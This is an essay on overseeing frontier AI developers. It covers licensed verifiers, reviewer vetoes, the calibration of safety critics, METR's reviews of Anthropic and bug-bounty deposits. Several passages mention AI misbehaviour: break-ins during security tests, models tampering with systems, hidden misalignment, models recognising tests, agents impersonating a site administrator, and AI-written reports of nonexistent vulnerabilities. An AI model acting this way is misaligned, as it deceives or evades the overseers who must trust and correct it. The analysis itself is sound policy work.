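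Refusing a certificate changes a company's behaviour only if the certificate is worth more to the company than what it must give up to get it. Suppose certification would save a developer $40 million in expected legal costs, but fixing a fault would delay a launch and cost $200 million. The developer will go without the certificate. This kind of authority therefore works best for small faults and cautious companies.

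A full shield also makes a reviewer's mistakes more harmful to other people. If a verifier wrongly certifies a dangerous model, the people it injures lose their claim against the company. SB 813 would have helped developers with undeserved certificates most, because they had the most lawsuits to fear. Connecticut's partial protection reduces this problem but gives companies less reason to apply.

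### Regulatory markets and competition

These schemes draw on what Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators compete for developers' business and can use different methods, but the government can revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the required outcomes. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system under the name "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

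Supporters argue that legislators know less about frontier models than the companies do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for fixing a single public standard but leaving the methods to competing verifiers, who can improve them. Competition could well lead to better methods. A verifier that found a way to check a model's training records in two days instead of two months would save its clients time and win business without being lenient. A government inspectorate with no rivals would have less reason to look for such a method.

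Critics reply that verifiers will also compete by being lenient, since the developer chooses and pays them. Supporters can answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence, but that threat works only if the government can detect leniency before a disaster happens. It probably can for common harms such as data breaches, by comparing how often they happen to each verifier's clients. For rare catastrophes, it would have to judge the verifiers' methods directly, which would take much of the expertise that the scheme assumes the government lacks.

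So regulatory markets still need a capable public agency, but the agency needs fewer experts because it can examine a sample of assessments instead of doing them all. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to take advice on licensing from panels of experts, which would help if the panel members did not depend on the same few companies for work.

Competition also requires several verifiers. Suppose only two organisations can assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. If the government revoked one's licence, half the developers would have to move to the other, which may not have room for them. Officials would therefore hesitate to revoke a licence, and the verifiers would know it. The bill asks Congress's audit office to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are, which would at least show whether there is a market.

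### Government testing in Washington and Brussels

A company cannot choose or dismiss a government tester, but it may be able to refuse the test. Anthropic's decision not to submit a model to Britain's institute showed how much a voluntary system depends on the company's goodwill.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The order asked for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework itself stayed secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president in September to publish it.

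Formally, this is private advice to the company and the government, but in practice the government has stronger powers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

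These episodes show that the US government can stop a model within days, without a new law. But because the testing framework is secret, companies can't know which findings would lead the government to act, and the public can't judge whether it acts consistently. An administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the government's freedom, but the affected company would get written reasons and review by a judge.

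The European Union combines weak reviewers with a strong regulator. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched properly but failed to find a qualified evaluator. The company picks the evaluator, who has no power to stop a release.

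The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can order its own evaluation of a model and demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, about four times what the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty for a single violation would total over a year.

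An external evaluator's criticism doesn't trigger any of these measures automatically, but it gives the Commission evidence and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is a weakness while there are few evaluators, because a company that sets demanding security conditions may find that nobody qualifies. The regulator could fix this by keeping its own list of evaluators and assigning one when a company's search fails.

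### Supervised self-regulation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-run private nonprofit, writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has to join. The firms pay for FINRA through fees but cannot choose who inspects them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

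These features distinguish FINRA from an ordinary trade association such as the Frontier Model Forum. A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's findings cannot resign and keep trading, and if the industry protects its own members, a public agency can overrule it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body for frontier AI in 2026. Its authority would depend on the same features. It would offer little more than advice if membership were voluntary and members could ignore its findings. It could have at least as much authority as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers if developers had to belong to it to release a frontier model and an agency reviewed its decisions.

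Frontier AI poses an extra difficulty because it has so few companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so its budget doesn't depend much on any one of them. A body for AI might have six main members, and when one was under review, the others would be its direct competitors. Members might agree to be gentle with one another, or they might welcome findings that delayed a rival. A governing board with a majority from outside the industry, like FINRA's, would reduce both dangers. So would staff who never took instructions from members about a particular case.

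American law also limits the power of private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI testing body with the power to block releases would probably need similar approval from an agency. That review would take time, but it would give companies some protection against mistakes.

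### What bank supervisors can do

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and the comparison is fair as to where they work and how much they see. Large American banks have teams of government examiners who follow the same institution all year, as METR's team now follows Anthropic.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank has to let examiners in and show them its records, and lying to them is a crime. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could complain in public but could not demand to see another document.

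Supervisors can also force a bank to change. They usually begin by listing problems that management has to correct, and the bank must report its progress. If it fails to correct them, the supervisors can fine the bank, limit its growth, remove its executives or issue an order that courts will enforce. In the worst cases the authorities can close the bank. An embedded evaluator can recommend any of these changes, but the company decides whether to make them.

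The last difference is job security. A bank cannot replace an examiner who criticises it, because she works for the supervisory agency. The bank has some influence over which agency supervises it, since it can apply for a different type of banking licence. The mortgage lender Countrywide changed its main federal supervisor this way in 2007, a year before its near-collapse and sale. But getting a new licence takes time and requires the new agency's agreement, whereas a developer could end a voluntary evaluation by sending a letter.

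Evaluators can publish their conclusions, which partly makes up for their missing powers if customers or legislators respond. But publication is much less useful when someone has to deal with the danger within days.

Powers also achieve little if supervisors hesitate to use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. They had legal authority and inside access, and they had identified many of the problems. Oversight of frontier AI would therefore need deadlines after which an unresolved finding automatically triggers a stronger consequence, so that no individual official has to decide when to confront the developer.

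### Does voluntary evaluation crowd out regulation?

Critics of voluntary schemes worry that these schemes make binding rules less likely. Companies can point to their auditors when legislators propose a law, and busy legislators may decide that the problem is under control. Trump's remarks when he signed the accord fit this pattern, since he called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

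Some experimental evidence from environmental policy supports this worry. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes by companies. All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in an industry had joined. The White House accord covers several of the leading American developers, so it may have a similar effect. However, participants in such experiments respond to a short description, while legislators also respond to accidents, and AI companies disclosed many in 2026.

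The reply is that a law needs an existing practice to build on, which lawmakers had when they wrote rules on safety frameworks. Verification seems to need this even more. Applicants for a FRONTIER Act licence would have to submit detailed plans for testing developers' safeguards, and they could hardly write credible ones if nobody had done such testing before. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

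Voluntary reviews probably both encourage regulation and delay it, and which effect is stronger depends on how much legislators can learn from them. METR's public reviews give legislators examples of what evaluators need to see and where companies resist. Legislators learn almost nothing from a confidential report to a board committee, but the company can still cite it as a reason not to legislate. Voluntary reviews are more likely to lead to regulation if they are public and if governments set a date for deciding whether to make them compulsory.

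A weak federal law can also block stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Its sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A single standard would save companies work and let verifiers concentrate on one set of requirements. But if the federal standard were too lenient, no state could try a stricter one. Connecticut's scheme might survive, since it appears to offer companies a benefit instead of imposing a duty.

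### Should a reviewer have a veto?

The case for a veto starts from the company's incentives. Any weaker consequence lets the company decide whether the danger is worth the profit, even though other people would suffer much of the harm. A veto also lets a reviewer block a launch until the company produces a better safety argument. If she could only publish her findings, the company could admit that its argument was weak and launch anyway.

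One argument against letting reviewers block launches is that they will raise false alarms. Out of 100 risk reports, the good reviewer in the earlier example would object to 18 of the 20 flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Those 8 mistakes cause embarrassment and extra work if she can only publish her objections, but if every objection blocks a launch, they cause 8 needless delays, which could cost the companies billions of dollars and keep useful models from the public.

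A veto may still be worth its cost, because the harms it prevents could be far larger. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and would prevent a $50 billion disaster if the reviewer's fear is correct. She should then block the launch whenever she puts the chance of disaster above 1 per cent. But if she blocks models with a chance just above that, about 99 of every 100 would have done no harm. Even though her decisions would be right on average, almost all of them would look like mistakes, and the companies could cite them to politicians.

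A veto increases the pressure on a reviewer. Companies would spend more on choosing friendly reviewers, challenging strict ones in court and offering jobs to their staff. Rivals might also encourage a reviewer to block a competitor. The reviewer may soften her findings because she knows that a critical one will stop a launch. Like the Gujarat auditors, whose readings clustered just inside the legal limit, reviewers with a veto would be tempted to rate many risks as just acceptable.

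A reviewer without a veto can be more candid. METR can call an argument inadequate without deciding whether the flaw justifies stopping a model that millions of people use. If every such criticism blocked a launch, METR might make fewer, and the public would learn less about ordinary weaknesses in companies' safety work.

These arguments favour separating the finding from the decision. The reviewer would report how likely and how severe she thinks the danger is, and a public official would decide whether to stop the model, as in the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. The official can weigh benefits and political questions that the reviewer has no special ability to judge. But officials may be slow or too close to the industry, and a dangerous model can cause harm while they deliberate.

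A short automatic pause would reduce that drawback. A reviewer who found an urgent danger could stop a release or an internal use for, say, 14 days. The model could then go ahead unless the official extended the pause with written reasons. A false alarm would delay the model by two weeks at most, and the official could not ignore a warning by doing nothing before the launch. The power would have to cover internal use, because a model can do serious harm before its release, as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests showed.

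## Calibrated and reflexive criticism

A reviewer's criticism is calibrated if how often and how strongly she objects matches how often and how badly the work she reviews is flawed. It is reflexive if she objects regardless of the work's merits. If she can pause a release for 14 days, companies and officials will want to know how often she is right. A reviewer who can only publish also needs to be accurate, because readers will act on her objections only if they usually point to real flaws.

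A forecaster is calibrated if about 30 per cent of the claims to which she gives a 30 per cent chance turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability she uses. A useful reviewer must also discriminate, which means giving higher chances of a serious flaw to the flawed safety cases than to the sound ones. If one safety case in five has a serious flaw, a reviewer who puts the chance at 20 per cent for every case is perfectly calibrated but does not help readers tell which cases are flawed.

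Criticism is reflexive if the critic would have written the same thing about a better report. She may still believe every word of it, and some of her objections will be correct because some reports are bad.

### Harsh, polite, balanced and moderate reviews

The tone of a review is a poor guide to whether its criticism is calibrated. If a company's monitoring misses nine attacks out of ten, a reviewer who calls it nearly useless is accurate, and a milder description would mislead readers. Mild criticism can also be reflexive. When a reviewer ends every review by saying that more evidence would be welcome, readers learn nothing from the remark, because she would say it of any report.

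Giving equal space to praise and blame is accurate only when the merits and faults are about equal. Moderate ratings can mislead in the same way. A reviewer who rates every developer "some concerns" will be too hard on the careful ones and too easy on the careless ones.

A single harsh text can also be better calibrated in some places than in others. Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can end METR's access is easy to check against the terms. But Gyges also wrote that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence for that is much weaker, because METR's shortcomings are poor evidence of what Amodei intended when he compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges acknowledged that Amodei might simply have been sincere.

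### Two reviewers and 100 safety cases

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 safety cases have a serious flaw. Reviewer A objects to 90 per cent of the flawed cases and 15 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewer B objects to 95 per cent of the flawed cases and 90 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 flawed cases | 18 | 19 |
| Objections to the 80 sound cases | 12 | 72 |
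| Chance of a serious flaw after an objection | 18 in 30, or 60% | 19 in 91, or about 21% |
| Chance of a serious flaw after silence | 2 in 70, or about 3% | 1 in 9, or about 11% |

An objection from A is much stronger evidence of a flaw than one from B, even though A misses two flaws and B misses only one. Counting only missed flaws would therefore favour the wrong reviewer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of a flaw by the rate at which a reviewer objects to flawed cases divided by the rate at which they object to sound ones. This ratio is 6 for A and about 1.06 for B. The odds start at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. A's objection raises them to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent, while B's raises the probability by just one percentage point.

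Suppose an official has time to investigate 30 cases. If she takes the 30 that A objected to, she will find 18 serious flaws. If she picks 30 at random from the 91 that B objected to, she can expect to find about six, the same as if she ignored B and picked from all 100. A sensible official will therefore stop reading B's objections, including the 19 correct ones.

Readers learn nothing about whether a particular case is flawed from a critic who objects to every case or a reviewer who approves every case. The chance of a flaw is still 20 per cent after either verdict, even though the critic may be known for courage and the reviewer for leniency.

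B can also make A's objections less useful. If each of them reviews all 100 cases, and the official sees the objections without knowing who wrote them, she has 121 objections, of which 37 concern flawed cases. She will rightly put the chance of a flaw at 31 per cent for each objection, about half the correct figure for one of A's. Calibrated reviewers therefore have reason to sign their work and keep a public record that distinguishes them from reflexive reviewers.

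### When a missed flaw costs more than a false alarm

Missing a flaw in a frontier developer's safety case could be far worse than objecting needlessly, and if so, a reviewer should object more often. Suppose a third reviewer states the probability that each of the same 100 cases is flawed. She puts 20 cases at 60 per cent, 30 at 20 per cent and 50 at 4 per cent. Her probabilities are accurate, so the groups contain 12, 6 and 2 flawed cases.

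A reviewer should object when the probability of a flaw times the harm from missing it exceeds the probability of no flaw times the harm from a false alarm. If missing a flaw is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm, she should object whenever the probability of a flaw is above 1/(*k* + 1).

| Cost of a missed flaw | She objects above | Objections | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
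| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Her beliefs are the same in every row. When a missed flaw counts 99 times as much, she objects to everything, and a reader who saw only her objections could not tell her from a reflexive critic. Her probabilities still identify 20 cases as 15 times as likely to be flawed as another 50. Calibration is a property of the probabilities a reviewer states, so counting her objections cannot show whether she is calibrated.

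Critics of AI companies often justify constant objection by pointing to the stakes. High stakes can make a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe reason enough to object, but they don't justify describing that chance as if it were 50 per cent.

### METR's two autumn reviews

In both of its reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR accepted that the risk was low but disputed part of the company's case. On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On 5 November, METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

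Such verdicts are coherent, though they can look like an attempt to please everyone. A doctor may think a lump is probably harmless and still say that the scan was too blurred to rule out cancer. In May, METR had rejected Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion, because METR's own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

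The claim of low risk is the hardest part of the autumn verdicts to check, because a year without a catastrophe raises the odds that the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent rather than 5 per cent by only about 5 per cent. The wording is also vague. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after the break-ins. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether the risk rose by half or tenfold.

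METR called the risk low in October mainly because it judged the models not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason is easier to test. Researchers could give saved copies of those models better tools and harder sabotage tasks, and a success would undermine the reason even if no harm had ever occurred. The reason also implies that the risk should rise as models improve, unless safeguards improve as well. If METR still called the risk low for the same reason after several much more capable models, readers should suspect that its verdict no longer depended on the evidence.

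People can test the criticism that the risk report was inadequate without waiting for a disaster, because it concerns an argument. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment that shows up across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Each of its four supporting arguments has a weaker conclusion, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments that each cut the odds to a third would together cut them by a factor of 81. But if all four assumed that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, an error in that assumption would weaken them all. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

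Researchers could train models to have hidden aims and see whether Anthropic's methods find them. If the methods caught nearly all of them, "far from adequate" would look too harsh, although planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident. If the methods missed many, METR's criticism would be right even if Anthropic's real models had no hidden aims.

The claim about the early-warning threshold is the most measurable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for reaching the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs.

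METR's main analysis found that a combined benchmark score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the ratio overstates the acceleration. Scores from later models will help show whether the July models were part of a lasting faster trend or a single jump.

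The cause is harder to establish. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October, but it called the estimate subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. In August it said that it had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than before. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed it. This evidence makes METR's "plausible" look reasonable, but a crossing in October would not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

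The word "plausible" is the weak point. It could mean a 10 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one, so hardly any later discovery could show METR wrong. A single outcome would not refute a stated 40 per cent, but readers could compare a record of such estimates with events. A modest probability is also reason enough to speak up about an early-warning threshold, because the threshold exists to prompt precautions before anyone is sure.

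In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By the autumn, METR estimated that the pace of research had about doubled, while AI was still mainly helping human researchers, which supports the objection. METR made both the objection and the estimate, but Anthropic's securities filing supports the same reading.

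METR tends to accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting part of its evidence, so a regular reader could have guessed the general form of the November verdict, but the details were harder to guess. METR criticised a staff survey in May, monitoring in October and an estimate of research speed in November. None of these criticisms would have fit another review, which is good evidence that they were not reflexive.

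### How adversarial a reviewer should be

Some people who follow AI companies think that reviewers and commentators are too lenient. They argue that people criticize too little because everyone benefits from criticism, but only the critic risks losing a future job, access or friends. Those who still speak up have often already given up hope of working at a developer, so the public hears from settled opponents and seldom from undecided insiders.

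They also argue that outsiders see too little of what companies do to give them the benefit of the doubt. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gave this as part of his reason for moving to METR. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose more, meet minimum standards and submit to independent assessment.

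Amodei accepts part of the case. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, he wrote that "something would be wrong" if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism basically every day (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

A well-calibrated reviewer can distrust what companies publish. A developer would probably publish a reassuring essay whether or not its models were safe, so the essay is weak evidence, for the same reason that B's objections are. A costly act, such as delaying a profitable model, is stronger evidence because a careless company would be less likely to do it. A reviewer who ignores essays and gives credit for costly acts is weighing evidence correctly, even if the company finds her hostile.

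The opposing worry is that people will start ignoring repeated alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that, other things equal, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Officials who read safety reviews may be more patient with false alarms than households deciding whether to take shelter. But they have many other documents to read, and companies will remind them of past warnings about harms that didn't happen.

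Loose language can waste attention even when the events are serious. Moody (2026) objected in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the word "rogue" suits clickbait headlines but hides important issues. He did not dismiss the incidents, which included agents that impersonated a website's administrator. A plain account of what the agents did would have been alarming enough, and more useful for preventing a repeat.

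Critics can also weaken a good case by adding weak complaints to it. Calvin's nine complaints about Anthropic ranged from its in-house chip team to a letter it sent to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the spending on chips, computing and automated research ordinary business, defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled the letter and two other episodes better. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger may reasonably object to the spending, but the long list let Amodei devote part of his answer to the complaints where his position was strongest.

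Indiscriminate pressure can also reduce openness. Anthropic's 186-page August risk report gives reviewers far more to fault than a three-page report would. If critics just count faults, the more open company will look worse, and its rivals will learn to publish less. Reviewers can avoid this by treating missing evidence as a reason for doubt.

The two camps are mostly worried about different stages of the work. More adversarial reviewers would help with the search. They should ask for what the company left out, attack its safeguards and doubt convenient explanations. When they write up the results, they should state how likely and how serious each problem is, including when a thorough search has found little. There may well be too few people searching and too many repeating general alarms, and hiring more investigators would help with both.

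### What pushes critics towards reflexive criticism

Audiences reward strong, simple claims, and critics can see that their qualifications usually don't spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's November assessment as a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's judgement was narrower and less certain. It applied to well-specified tasks, some of the team did not share it, and the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

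She can keep the qualifications and still be alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote of the same assessment that "we are running out of time", but also gave METR's range and said the estimates could be wrong. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That claim has a condition and a date, so readers can check it in November 2027, whereas they could never check a general complaint that AI companies are reckless.

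Donors can have a similar influence without asking for anything. An organisation that raises money to reduce a danger will find fundraising harder after it reports that the danger is smaller than people thought. METR's refusal of company money protects it from wanting to please developers, but not from wanting to please donors who are afraid of AI.

Identity matters most for critics known as opponents of the companies. If such a critic praises a risk report, her allies may suspect that the company has won her over, so it is safer for her to say nothing. Reviewers can also have strong views of their own. Before joining METR, Benton wrote that AI companies were on track to impose unprecedented risk on society and that humanity might not survive. He also wrote warmly of his former colleagues at Anthropic, so he has personal reasons to err in either direction. His findings will be most persuasive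 when they contradict what he expected.

The strongest incentive to object too often is probably that critics are rarely penalized for false alarms. If a reviewer approves a model and it causes a disaster, everyone can trace the mistake to her. If she objects and nothing happens, she can say that the company heeded her warning, or that the disaster is still to come. If her objection delays a safe model, the delay harms the company and its customers, not her, and nobody can prove that an earlier release would have been harmless. B's 72 false alarms had no consequences for her, while the one flaw she missed could end her career, so objecting less would be against her own interest.

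## Rewarding reviewers for accuracy

Reviewer B would raise fewer false alarms if she were penalised for each one, but someone has to decide which alarms were false. Gujarat's back-checks could show which pollution readings were wrong, but an AI safety review contains few such measurements, so anyone who wants to reward accuracy has to find or create questions with checkable answers. The developer must not be able to influence whoever checks the answers, and the reward must not favour easy questions over important ones.

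### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a stated probability according to what then happens. The best-known one, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A reviewer who gives a 30 per cent chance that a safety case has a serious flaw receives a penalty of 0.49 if it has one and 0.09 if it does not.

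If she believes 30 per cent and says so, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. She could please the company by saying 0 per cent, but then she has a 30 per cent chance of a penalty of 1, so her expected penalty is 0.30. If she says 90 per cent to look tough, it is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 0.57. In general, a reviewer who believes *q* and says *r* adds (*r* − *q*)² to her expected penalty, so she does best by saying what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

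The extra penalty is a square, so it is tiny for small probabilities. A reviewer who thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and says zero adds only 0.0001 to her expected penalty. At $100,000 per point, the lie costs her $10. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, imposes an unlimited penalty if an event she called impossible happens, but nobody could collect it. In any case, the reviewer would probably retire before a catastrophe tested her forecast.

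Waiting for a disaster and then honouring whoever predicted it would reward the wrong people. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who has the same information but always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. Among just the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Grading reviewers only on catastrophes therefore encourages them to predict catastrophe every time. Italian prosecutors judged scientists this way after the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted them only in 2015.

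Reviewers can instead give probabilities for nearer events that are related to the danger:

- a serious incident at the company within six months
- a failed replication, in which a second team reruns one of the company's tests and gets a materially different result
- a later judgement that a model had already crossed a threshold by a given date

The company is usually the first to learn of an incident, and it may learn late. A reviewer who had predicted in January 2026 that Anthropic would have an incident by the end of June would have looked wrong for most of July, until the company disclosed the April break-ins. Graders must therefore be willing to reopen old scores. Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, so an outside panel would have to make that judgement for scoring. Replications are harder for a company to influence if the second team works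 from a copy of the model that the company can't alter. But they matter least of the three, since a second team could reproduce the score on a virology test that measures the wrong thing.

A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If the company repairs its monitoring because a reviewer said it would fail, no incident occurs, and the reviewer is penalized for a useful warning. Graders can avoid this by asking whether the flaw existed in the version she reviewed.

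Checking every claim would be expensive. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a cheaper method for AI agents, which would also work for human reviewers. After the agents have committed to their reports, a platform checks a random sample of their claims. If it checks one claim in four, for example, it multiplies the pay for each checked claim by four. The expected reward for each claim is then the same as if the platform had checked them all, although a small firm may dislike the added risk.

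A scoring rule works only if the reviewer has no other interest in what she says. Building on earlier work by Boutilier, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent who is scored on its estimate of the chance that an action will succeed and who also gains if the estimate leads to approval. One of their applications is AI agents that ask for permission to act, but the analysis also applies to a reviewer who hopes that a satisfied client will hire her again.

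Suppose an official wants to approve models that have at least an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The reviewer loses $100,000 per point of her Brier score, and an approval is worth $1,000 to her. If she believes 80 per cent, claiming 90 per cent has an expected cost of $1,000, which the approval would just cover. The official can therefore set the bar at 90 per cent, because a reviewer who believes less than 80 per cent would expect to lose more than $1,000 by claiming 90. But no bar works once an approval is worth more than $4,000, because that is the expected cost of claiming certainty when she believes 80 per cent. The hope of a repeat contract could easily be worth more than that, so even with accuracy pay, the developer should not choose the reviewer.

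### Bounties and deposits

Software companies have long paid outsiders for each security flaw they report. These bounties don't require anyone to estimate probabilities, and they encourage people to search where the company has not looked. Their weakness is that they don't charge people for invalid reports.

With a bounty of $1,000 and a filing cost of $20, any report with more than a 2 per cent chance of acceptance is worth filing. If the reporter must also put down a $200 deposit, which she loses if the report is rejected, she gains on average only if 1,000*p* − 200(1 − *p*) − 20 is above zero, where *p* is the chance of acceptance. This raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The deposit matters more as AI makes reports cheaper to write. If the filing cost falls from $20 to $1, the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent without a deposit, but stays at about 17 per cent with one.

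Curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps 30 billion installations, began paying bounties for vulnerability reports in April 2019 and asked for no deposit. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), recounts in *The pressure* and earlier posts that it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. In the early years, more than 15 per cent of reports turned out to be real. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as people submitted AI-written reports, which often described vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Disproving these reports wore down the volunteers and staff, and Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

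Stenberg suspected that the money was a big part of the problem, but the evidence is mixed. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same period. Reports to curl fell sharply at first after it stopped paying, but by May it was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* puts the share of reports that were confirmed at 15 to 16 per cent that spring. Stenberg's explanation was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI models probably improved the reports more than ending the bounty did.

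Reports are now mostly accurate but exaggerate how much the problem matters. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in November from a free scanning service run by Anthropic. Curl confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. But the same service had earlier found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, and a rule that excluded reporters with a low success rate might have kept that report out too.

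Other companies have also had to limit reports. Google complained in March about invented bugs and low-impact reports, and in October 2026 it stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*; Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Apple instead capped the number of reports a researcher may have open, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. A cap makes researchers choose their best findings without asking them for money, but it also holds back those who have many good ones.

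Stenberg rejected an entrance fee because international payments and refunds are a burden and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Those objections are strong for a project that takes reports from anyone in the world but weak for half a dozen review teams under contract, since the client could deduct lost deposits from their fees. The size of the deposit still needs care. A $200 deposit sets the bar at 18 per cent, which is above the average success rate in curl's good years, so it might have put off honest reporters who were unsure of their findings. A deposit of about $90 would set the bar at 10 per cent.

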